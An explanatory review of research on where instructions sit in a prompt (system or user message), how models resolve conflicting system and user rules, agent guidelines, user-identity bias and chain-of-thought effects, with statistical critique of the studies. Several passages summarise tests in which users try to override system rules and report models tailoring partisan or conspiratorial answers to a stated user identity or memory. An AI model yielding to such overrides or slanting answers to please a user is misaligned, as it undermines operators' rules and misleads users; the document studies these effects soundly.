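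Neither lead is statistically clear, since each has a margin of error of about 5 points on 470 prompts. The evidence that placement affects the two models differently is somewhat stronger, because the 8.6-point difference exceeds its margin of about 7.4 points even if all four runs are treated as independent. An evaluator who ran only one version could reasonably report that the two models were close, but could not know that which one led depended on the placement.

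Rules of this kind matter on ordinary benchmarks too, because the marking script has to be able to find the model's answer. Suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of the questions and uses the required format 90% of the time when the instruction is in the system message, but 96% of the time when it is in the user message. If knowledge and formatting are unrelated, its scores will be 72% and 76.8%. Moving the instruction changes the score by 4.8 pp, although the model's knowledge is the same.

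### What training contributes

The six models differ in size, architecture and training, so the table cannot show which of these causes the placement effect. For a more controlled comparison, Mu and colleagues took the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on two similarly sized sets of example conversations.

The first set, SFT (supervised fine-tuning), comes entirely from SlimOrca, a collection with generic system messages that, for example, tell the model it is an AI assistant and should answer in detail. The second set, SFT+, has about 151,000 examples, of which 20,000 are from SlimOrca. The rest include realistic assistants with specific rules, detailed personas, tool use, attempts to override the system message, and real user conversations.

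| Training data | Constraints in system message | Constraints in user message | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.9% | 53.4% | +2.5 pp |
| SFT+ | 59.6% | 56.0% | −3.6 pp |

The richer data raised the system score by 8.7 points and the user score by only 2.6. The base model was the same both times, so the difference must come from the training. Mu and colleagues conclude that following precise instructions in a system message may require explicit training.

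The gain in the system score is larger than the noise. The reversal is less certain, because the two placement effects differ by 6.1 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points if the four runs were independent. The result also varied with the base model. On system-placed constraints, the same change in training data raised the scores of Olmo 2 7B by 9.4 points, Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.9 and Llama 3.2 3B by 0.7. Mu and colleagues give no user-message scores for these three models. They also did not remove the parts of SFT+ one at a time, so it is unclear which kind of example helped. One part trains general instruction following, which might help under either placement.

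A further stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), had a larger effect on the system score. DPO teaches a model to favour the better reply in a pair. Many of the worse replies here came from a model that often ignored its system message. DPO raised the System-IFEval score of the Llama 3 8B model with SFT+ from 59.4% to 77.9%.

Training could also explain why placement made almost no difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mu and colleagues suspect that Google trained it more extensively on system messages, but Google has not published the details. DeepSeek-R1, whose template leaves the system text unmarked, scored 74.7% on the system version, close to V3's score. There is no user-message score for R1, so we cannot tell from this result whether the unmarked template contributes to the effect.

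### Up to 160 rules in one prompt

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav used longer lists of rules and newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off. Each model wrote short essays with 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules to follow.

Five rules were always present. They set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Every other rule required or prohibited a particular word. Eliav put the rules either in the system message or in the user message before the essay task, leaving the system message empty in the second case. As in System-IFEval, the order of the text stayed the same. Eliav also wrote the rules in four formats (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and collected 20 essays for every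 combination, or 960 per model.

The share of essays that followed every rule fell quickly as the number of rules grew. With 10 rules, it ranged from 59% for Qwen 27B to 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. With 40 rules, the best model reached 31%, and with 80, none exceeded 2%. With 160 rules, no essay followed them all, so Eliav compared the placements by the share of individual rules that the models followed.

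| Model | Placement effect with 160 rules |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 pp |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 pp |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 pp |

The effects are about as large as in System-IFEval but go in both directions, even within the Qwen family, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

The two tests measure different things, so their results do not show that newer models have reversed the earlier pattern. At 160 rules, 155 concern single words, so the score mostly reflects how well a model keeps track of a long word list. A benchmark prompt with one or two format instructions is more like System-IFEval. Eliav's tables combine the two placements at the smaller numbers of rules, so they do not show how placement affected scores with 10 rules.

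Results across all the numbers of rules suggest that the effect of placement on two models is not limited to prompts with 160 rules. Eliav used a fitted curve to estimate the point at which each model's performance declines most steeply. Moving the rules to the user message raised that point from about 98 rules to 104 for Claude Haiku and lowered it from about 82 to 46 for Gemini Flash, the same directions as in the table.

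In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) made the same move with a short note of advice instead of rules. The move changed Qwen3.5-27B's error rate by only a few percentage points.

### Are the intervals too narrow?

Eliav calls the effects for four of the five models statistically distinguishable because the 95% intervals for the two placements do not overlap. Each placement had 80 essays with 160 rules each, or 12,800 rule checks. Eliav must have treated those checks as separate observations, because intervals of this type based on only 80 essays would be too wide to separate scores 1.8 points apart.

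But rule checks within one essay are not independent. An essay that stops early will miss many of the required words at once, as well as the closing sentence. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of checks per essay and ρ is the average correlation between two checks in the same essay. If ρ is zero, the factor is 1. If all the checks in an essay always passed or failed together, ρ would be 1 and the factor would be √m, so the 160 checks would carry no more information than one.

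Even a small correlation matters with 160 checks. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a difference between placements, assuming models follow about 80% of the rules.

| Correlation within an essay (ρ) | Factor | Margin on the placement effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | ±1.0 pp |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | ±2.0 pp |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | ±2.9 pp |
| 0.10 | 4.1 | ±4.0 pp |
| 0.20 | 5.7 | ±5.6 pp |

Qwen 27B's effect of −1.8 pp comes into doubt at a correlation of 0.02. The other three effects hold at 0.10, and Qwen 35B's effect of 5.1 pp comes into doubt only at about 0.20. The true correlation is hard to guess. A long essay has room for more required words but also more chances to use a prohibited one, which would lower the average correlation. Miller's correction for grouped questions on DROP tripled the standard error, and the three larger effects would still hold after a similar correction here.

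The Gemini Flash result has another problem, which wider intervals would not solve. With 40 or more rules in prose or table format, the model's visible output often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Eliav counted such outputs as failures. If a missing essay fails every rule, each one among a placement's 80 outputs lowers that placement's score by about 1 point, so nine extra missing essays on the user side could account for the whole −8.7 pp. Placement would still have affected the output, but by making the model fail to deliver an essay more often rather than by making it follow fewer rules in the essays it wrote.

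Eliav released the raw outputs, so anyone can check both points. To address the first, one can calculate the share of rules followed in each essay and compare the 80 shares for one placement with the 80 for the other. Counting the missing essays separately addresses the second.

### When the two messages contradict each other

In all the tests so far, the model could in principle follow every instruction it received. Other benchmarks put a rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user message. The model cannot follow both, and developers generally intend the system message to take priority. These benchmarks measure whether the model applies that priority, which it may fail to do even if it follows system rules well when nothing contradicts them.

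*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints. In one test, the system message required at least 10 sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than 5. Each pair was tested both ways round, with each constraint placed once in the system message, for a total of 1,200 tests. Given one constraint alone, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the system message in only 10% to 46% of cases on average. With an added sentence telling it to always follow the system constraint, GPT-4o reached 64% on the simpler prompts, the highest rate in the study. The user's constraint also came after the system's, so these low rates may reflect order as well as role.

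*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark built from IFEval, measures the effects of placement and conflict using the same rules. It tests each model in three ways. The results shown here are for single-turn prompts, and the scores average strict and loose marking.

| Model | Everything in user message | Rules in system message, no conflict | Rules in system message, user contradicts them |
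|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 |

The average placement effect in the first two columns is 4.1 points, which agrees reasonably well with System-IFEval. A conflicting user message then lowers scores by 36 to 69 points. The two effects are most clearly separate in Qwen-2 72B, where moving the rules to the system message made almost no difference but a conflicting user message lowered the score by 46 points.

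The effect of placement also depends on the kind of rule, and system placement may help a model with one kind but hurt it with another. Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell 12.5 points when format rules moved to the system message. In another IHEval task, the model must grant access only to users who enter the right password. System placement raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score on that task from 87.1 to 97.6 when the user message contained no attack.

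Which model follows system-message rules better can also depend on whether users try to get around them. In Mu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 86.6% to 78.1% on System-IFEval, where users don't try to get around the rules. On another test, where they do, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and Gemini 67.0%.

Benchmark prompts can accidentally contain conflicting instructions. For example, an evaluator may require a one-line answer in the system message when the question includes an instruction to show all working. The model cannot follow both. Moving the evaluator's instruction to the user message changes which instruction has priority, and the resulting change in score would look like an ordinary placement effect. Evaluators can avoid this by checking the questions for embedded instructions before comparing placements.

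### Conflict handling in newer models

Newer models handle conflicts much better, though unevenly. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. When user requests challenged a system rule, the models upheld the rule 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. Without a conflict, the average was 96.6%. These tasks differ from those of Geng and colleagues, so the higher numbers do not measure progress exactly, but a rate near 98% leaves little doubt that a model can learn to put system rules ahead of user requests.

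The wording of the system rule greatly affected how often models followed it. McCauley and colleagues compared plain rules with versions that also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. When requests directly asked for a violation, average compliance with the rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B's compliance rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, so the wording accounted for much of its weakness with plain rules.

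Training on conflicts can improve this ability without much effect on other tasks. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on pairs of instructions that each told the model to process the other. For example, the system message asks for the user's text inside XML tags, and the user asks for the system message with its upper and lower case swapped. The training raised conflict resistance, defined as performance under conflict divided by performance without it, by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Their average scores over eight tests without conflicts changed by +1.7 and −1.1 points.

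The two abilities may still overlap somewhat. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on adversarial conflicts. Its score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user rose from 84% to 95%, and its System-IFEval score rose from 92% to 96%. Guo and colleagues tested only the system version, so the placement effect for this model is unknown. However, moving the constraints to the user message could add at most 4 points to the 96% score, less than it added for four of the six models that Mu and colleagues tested.

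## Advice to agents and facts about people, by placement

Researchers have placed advice to agents and facts about users in the system message and in the user message. An agent is a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser. The results are harder to interpret than those for rules, partly because the text changed along with the placement. It is also easy to check whether a reply followed a rule such as a word limit, but advice is only useful if the agent then solves more tasks, and a fact about the user may not call for any change in the answer.

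### Guidelines that agents learned on the job

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, built a team of four agents in which a planner hands parts of a task to a web searcher, an analyst and a browser operator. GPT-4.1 ran the planner and the browser operator, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the other two. After an error or a completed sub-task, GPT-4.1 reads the log, drafts two short guidelines and keeps the better one. One guideline was to list synonyms for a label before looking for it in figures. Some guidelines apply only to the current task, but those that GPT-4.1 rates as general, with a confidence of at least 0.85, carry over to later tasks.

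Pei and colleagues tested four placements of guidelines on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires web searches, tools and several steps of reasoning. Two placements put every guideline in the same message. The split version put general guidelines in the system message and task-specific ones in the user message. The hybrid put guidelines saved from earlier tasks in the system message and newly written ones in the user message. The numbers of tasks solved in the table are calculated from the percentages, each of which matches a whole number out of 165.

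| Placement | Accuracy | Tasks solved | Errors | Step-limit hits | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.73% | 54 | 1,714 | 255 | 9,824 |
| All in system message | 46.06% | 76 | 1,461 | 227 | 7,430 |
| All in user message | 41.21% | 68 | 1,000 | 130 | 7,408 |
| Split | 35.76% | 59 | 1,204 | 141 | 7,319 |
| Hybrid | 43.64% | 72 | 1,109 | 139 | 6,620 |

### A difference of eight tasks

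The placement effect is −4.8 pp, a difference of eight tasks in favour of the system message. For two independent runs, that difference has a standard error of 5.5 pp and a 95% interval of about −16 to +6 pp, so it is weak evidence that either placement is better.

A paired analysis would probably not change this. With a net difference of eight tasks, the paired test would be significant only if no more than 16 tasks had changed outcome. Agents' results vary more than that. Pei and colleagues ran two versions of their system, one with guidelines that favoured efficiency and one with guidelines that favoured thoroughness. The two solved 74 and 76 tasks, but on 38 tasks only one of them succeeded. Even when Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, repeated the same configuration of a DeepSeek V3.2 agent on a benchmark of simulated apps, about 32 of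 168 tasks changed outcome. If 32 tasks change at random, the net difference has a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 tasks, so a gap of eight is not unusual.

The benefit of having guidelines is clearer. System placement solved 22 more tasks than the baseline, a gain of 13.3 pp (interval about 3 to 24 pp). The true gain may be larger, because the baseline may have had an extra attempt. Pei and colleagues state that every method got two runs per task and needed only one success, yet they report the same 46.06% for system placement and for the thoroughness version on its own.

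The test also does not isolate placement, because the agents wrote their guidelines during the run and each run ended up with a different collection. With user placement, the agents made 1,648 guideline updates and loaded general guidelines 1,990 times, compared with 1,379 updates and 2,962 loads with system placement. A good guideline found early can help with many later tasks, so luck does not average out as it would over independent questions. A cleaner test would put the same fixed list of guidelines in each position. It would also use one model throughout, because the better placement depended on the model in Eliav's experiment with long lists of rules, and the same placement could help some models in a mixed team and hurt others.

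### Did the agents stop too early?

Putting the guidelines in the user message cut errors by 42% from the baseline, while putting them in the system message cut errors by only 15%, yet agents solved more tasks with system placement. Pei and colleagues suggest that the cause is over-compliance. In their account, an agent treats guidelines in the user message as direct orders, follows them too strictly and ends its work early, but treats guidelines in the system message as background and feels free to explore. As evidence, they report that agents with user placement often restated the guidelines and hit the step limit less often.

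They call this a hypothesis and did not test it with a separate experiment. The step counts do not fit it well, because agents that stopped early should have taken fewer steps, but both placements averaged about 45 steps per task. Early stopping could still have occurred if the agents started more sub-tasks and abandoned each one sooner. A direct test would be to include an instruction to keep exploring in the user-placed guidelines and check whether the agents then complete the lost tasks.

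The gap between system and user placement in errors and step-limit hits may also be smaller than the table suggests. A later table in the paper pairs the score of 46.06% with 1,109 errors, and another lists 139 step-limit hits for SCOPE. In the placement test, both counts are listed for the hybrid. If they belong to system placement, it had 109 more errors than user placement, not 461, and 9 more step-limit hits, not 97.

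Pei and colleagues attribute the split version's poor result to conflicting priorities between the two messages. But the hybrid also divides the guidelines between the messages, and it solved 13 more tasks. By their description, the two versions differ only in where a new general guideline goes during the task that produced it. Such a small difference seems unlikely to account for 13 tasks, so chance is a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

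### Telling a model who the user is

In many products, the model receives facts about the user, either from a stored profile or from the user's own messages. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) studied how the placement of such facts affects bias. The study used six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 demographic groups defined by characteristics such as religion, ethnicity, health and political opinion.

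In the first experiment, they told the model that the user belonged to one group and asked for 200 words about another, for every combination of groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let sᵢⱼ be the score when the user belongs to group i and the text describes group j. The bias for group j is

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

If the most negative description of centrists scores 0.7 and the least negative 0.1, the bias for centrists is 0.6. A high value means that the description depends heavily on who is asking, which is different from being harsh towards everyone. The table shows the average bias over the 50 described groups with the identity in the system message, minus the average with it in the user message. (The order of subtraction is the reverse of that in the placement effect.)

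| Model | Extra bias with the system message |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

The differences are larger for the bigger model from each company. Neumann and colleagues write that system prompts consistently produced more bias in all six models, but GPT-4o mini is an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists are an example of the largest difference. With the user's identity in the system message, the model described centrists to a socialist as preserving a status quo that exploits workers, and to a nationalist as lacking courage. With the identity in the user message, both got nearly the same neutral paragraph.

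### The wording moved too

The two conditions differed in wording as well as placement. In one, the user message was "I am" followed by the identity, and the system message was the usual sentence about being a helpful assistant. In the other, the system message gave the user's identity and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction will write a partisan description for a partisan user. The extra bias could therefore come from the instruction, the placement or both. Testing the full system text in the user message too would have separated these effects.

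The measure's second weakness is that a range over 50 users depends on the two most extreme texts, so it picks up any variation in wording, whatever the cause. If scores varied randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the expected range would still be about 0.22. Testing 50 irrelevant facts about the user in both positions would show how much of the measured bias is background variation.

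The second experiment asked for decisions. Each of 40 scenarios had four cases to rank by priority, for example patients waiting for an organ, and the user's identity had no bearing on the right order. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ. Four cases form six pairs, and without ties

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In one transplant scenario with a user identified as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D under system placement and A, B, C, D under user placement. Only B and C changed order, so five of the six pairs agree and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

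In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an explicitly stated identity moved rankings further from those given without any identity when it was in the system prompt. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through likes, habits and values, the three larger models showed the opposite pattern. The two placements also produced different rankings in all six models, but any change in wording can be expected to cause some disagreement. Without repeated runs or a neutral rewording for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to placement.

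### Bias tests with a single placement

Despite these problems, the results show that testing for bias with one prompt can mislead. An auditor who told Claude 3.5 Sonnet "I am a socialist" would have seen little sign that it adapted its descriptions to the user's politics, but a company that put the same fact in the system message, with an instruction to respect it, would have got partisan text from the same model. A bias test therefore has to use the same prompt placement and wording as the product it assesses.

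Studies of personalisation put information about the user in different places. *PRISM-X* (2026) puts users' demographic details in the system prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) puts a short memory note before the question, under a user tag. It compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as ways of conveying identity, and finds that the conclusions vary with the cue used. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tried five prompt designs that differed in placement and other respects, then used one for all its main tests. If two such studies disagree about a model's bias, the prompts may be the reason.

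Facts about the user can change a model's answers even when they are placed in a user message. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, always giving the same ten search results for each question. A hidden user message just before the question contained a one-sentence memory about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, the share of answers that cited that publisher among the first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited articles with false or conspiratorial claims from 24% to 54%.

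Hagar's design includes a type of control that *Position is Power* lacks, a memory stating only that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. This memory had no detectable effect on average. Hagar tested only one placement, so the results do not show whether memories would have more influence in the system message. The same software can place memories there, so researchers could use it to test this.

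### Removing the system prompt altogether

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deleting a system prompt, a larger change than moving it. They used EvolIF, a benchmark of long conversations in which a simulated user keeps adding, changing and dropping constraints and switching topics. A conversation ends after three failed turns in a row. The researchers removed the system prompt, which normally explains the task to the model, from 50 randomly chosen conversations. They then measured robustness, the share of turns in which the model met every constraint, averaged over conversations.

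| Model | With system prompt | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% | −9.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% | −3.0 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7% | 37.5% | +1.9 pp |

Gemini's conversations also shortened, from an average of almost 16 turns to 11. Its lead over Llama fell from 26 points to 15, so the system prompt accounted for a large part of the measured gap.

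The smaller changes may be noise. Jia and colleagues give no error margins, and 50 conversations is a small sample. In the full benchmark, three language models each wrote the user's side of 50 conversations, and DeepSeek's robustness ranged from 38% to 48% across the three sets. Using the same conversations with and without the system prompt removes some of that variation, but Llama's gain of 1.9 points is still weak evidence that the prompt hurt it.

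The amount of advice also matters, and the best amount differs between models. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without learned guidelines and 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without guidelines, 51.2% with its full set of 199, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

Placement experiments can accidentally change whether the model has a system message at all. Eliav left the system message empty after moving the rules to the user message, whereas Neumann and colleagues kept a standard sentence in it. If the score changes when the system message is left empty, the cause could be the rules' new position or the missing system message. Evaluators can separate the two effects by keeping the same neutral sentence in the system message under both placements, then running one more test without it.

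## Asking a model to reason step by step

Moving text between the system message and the user message rarely changed a score by more than about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to reason step by step has raised scores by more than 80 points on some tasks and lowered them by 10 on others. Part of that range comes from differences between the tasks, and the rest comes from how the direct-answer score is measured. That score depends on how firmly the prompt stops the model from reasoning and on whether the marking script can parse a short reply.

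### The first experiments

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight solved arithmetic problems before each test question. The standard prompt gave only the final answer to each solved problem, while the new prompt also included a few sentences of working before the answer, which they called a chain of thought. Adding the working raised the score of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

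Small models of the time did not benefit from writing out steps. PaLM 8B's score went from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem required. In a collection of word problems sorted by difficulty, written steps raised PaLM 540B's score from 42.2% to 94.7% on multi-step problems but left it at 94.1% on problems that took one operation.

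To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues altered the examples for LaMDA 137B, another Google model. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% with a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% with the steps after the answer. So the steps helped only when they had meaning and came before the answer. However, the row of dots was only as long as the equation for the problem, so it gave the model less extra computation than a full chain of thought.

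Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without any examples. Beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score of an OpenAI GPT-3 model from 10.4% to 40.7%.

### Where the gains were in 2024

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and data. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve, such as tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% with a direct prompt and 56.8% with chain of thought. Where a paper reported several prompts of one kind, Sprague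 and colleagues used the best result, which tends to inflate the scores for both kinds.

They then ran their own tests in 2024, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives the averages over the models.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 pp |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 pp |
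| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 pp |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 pp |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 pp |

"Soft reasoning" means problems in everyday language that take more than one simple inference, such as a murder mystery. The average effect in that row is small, but individual effects are large in both directions. On a task about assigning people to jobs, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 63.2% to 80.4% and lowered the score of Phi-3 Small, a Microsoft model, from 61.6% to 47.2%.

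The gains in the last three rows are small, but 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset there improved significantly even under a strict correction for the number of tests. Nearly half of those 59 were on the broad exam MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, so Sprague and colleagues looked for the questions responsible. They split each exam by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The results below are averages over their 14 models.

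| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with an equals sign | 10% | 42% |
| Reasoning effect on the whole exam | +3.6 pp | +11.7 pp |
| Part of that effect from questions with an equals sign | 57% | 89% |
| Reasoning effect on questions with an equals sign | about +21 pp | about +25 pp |
| Reasoning effect on the other questions | about +2 pp | about +2 pp |

Sprague and colleagues write that as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign, but the share varied widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 53% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The claim that nearly all the gain comes from such questions fits MMLU-Pro much better than MMLU, because MMLU has nine times as many questions without an equals sign as with one, and their small gains add up.

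The split also depends on what the model wrote. A question about business counts as mathematical if the model solved it with an equation, so an evaluator cannot sort the questions this way until the model has answered them.

### Planning a calculation and carrying it out

To solve a word problem, a model must work out which calculation to do and then do it. Sprague and colleagues separated the two stages by making models write a formal plan first. The plan was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of formal statements for logic. In one condition, the model then had to give the answer at once. In another, it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third, an ordinary computer program executed the plan. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K-Hard contains the GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and ContextHub tests logical deduction.

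| What happens before the answer | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.1% | 4.4% | 23.0% |
| Model writes a plan | 19.6% | 5.5% | 55.8% |
| Model writes a plan and works through it | 78.7% | 32.4% | 64.8% |
| Model writes an ordinary chain of thought | 86.4% | 32.4% | 73.0% |
| Model writes a plan and a program executes it | 80.3% | 57.9% | 84.2% |

On GSM8K, Llama wrote programs that gave the right answer when executed for about 80% of the problems. But when it had to state the answer itself right after writing a program, it was right only 20% of the time, no better than when it wrote no program. (The two conditions used different prompts, so the programs were not identical.) Llama could therefore set up the problems, and its weakness in answering directly was in the arithmetic.

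Arithmetic errors also limit what written steps can do. On problems with large numbers, the model made mistakes in its working, and executing the plan on a computer scored 25 points higher than chain of thought. On ordinary GSM8K, chain of thought scored higher than the executed plan for three of the four models tested.

The logic results fit this pattern less well. On ContextHub, the plan alone accounted for 33 of the 50 points that Llama gained from a chain of thought. Llama's direct score was 23%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Some of the improvement may come from the plan correcting a bias towards one answer.

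### Two models on 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the effect of step-by-step reasoning against a very strict direct-answer condition. They tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on GSM8K, on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts) and on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The prompts differed only in the system message, which requested either step-by-step reasoning or the answer alone. Direct replies were about one token long, while replies with reasoning averaged 197 tokens for Llama and 245 for Qwen.

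Reasoning raised the average score by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen. The table shows some of the tasks behind those averages.

| Task | Llama, direct | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, direct | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Arithmetic with several operations | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Tracking five objects through swaps | 16% | 58% | 19% | 84% |
| Deciding who is lying | 51% | 92% | 58% | 95% |
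| Ordering seven objects from clues | 30% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Judging causes | 53% | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Choosing a similar film | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| Finding a humorous change to a name | 71% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 52% | 77% |

Most of the losses are small enough to be chance. These tasks have about 250 questions each, so the margin of error on a difference is 8 to 9 points if the two runs are independent. Llama's losses on films and names slightly exceed that margin, but Qwen's three losses do not. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that the film and name tasks don't need steps that build on one another, and that writing steps anyway can lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

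### Moving a hidden state into the direct run

Llama 3.1 8B solves 9% of the GSM8K problems with a direct prompt and 85% with a reasoning prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas used activation patching to investigate why. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. They ran the reasoning prompt and saved the hidden states of all the generated tokens at three late layers. They then ran the direct prompt on the same question. Just before the model produced its first answer token, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved states from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every saved state and recorded which ones led to the right answer.

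On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's produced the correct answer. Lucky guesses raise the share on tasks with two possible answers, where Qwen's was 46%. The GSM8K figures are more informative because a lucky guess is very unlikely. On GSM8K, about 26% of Llama's states and 30% of Qwen's produced the right number, compared with 9% and 20% when the models answered directly.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used the same method in an earlier experiment, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They found that at least one patch gave the right answer for over 99% of GSM8K questions, including nearly all of those where the written reasoning had reached a wrong answer. That figure needs some caution because a single success was enough, and they patched every token at about half of the layers, which for Llama means well over 2,000 attempts on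 a typical question. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of the patches still succeeded. The content of the states clearly mattered, but with that many attempts some questions would have counted as solved without it.

In the earlier experiment, patches may have worked largely by starting the model on the problem, despite the instruction to show no steps, rather than by getting it to state an answer it already had. States from the first quarter of the written reasoning worked more often than states from the last quarter (34% against 22% for Llama), although the model had not yet done most of the calculation at that stage. States from verbs worked 42% of the time, and states from the numbers going into a calculation only 13%. Patches from verbs and names also tended to make the model write out its reasoning.

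### Directions built with the answer key

Mehrafarin and Konstas went on to combine the saved states. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked (c⁺) and the states that had failed (c⁻), and computed a direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They ran the direct prompt again, but before the model wrote anything, they turned the prompt's last hidden state once to point along d. Average accuracy over the 25 tasks rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, 16 and 10 points above their scores with full reasoning. This method used only 19 tokens per reply.

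Neither model could get these scores on a new test, because sorting the states into c⁺ and c⁻ requires the correct answers. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the states that count as successes are those that made the model write "B", and their average may carry little more than that letter. Llama reached 100% with three tokens per reply on a task about true and false expressions, as would be expected if the average leaked the answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a simple predictor to find the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct prompting.

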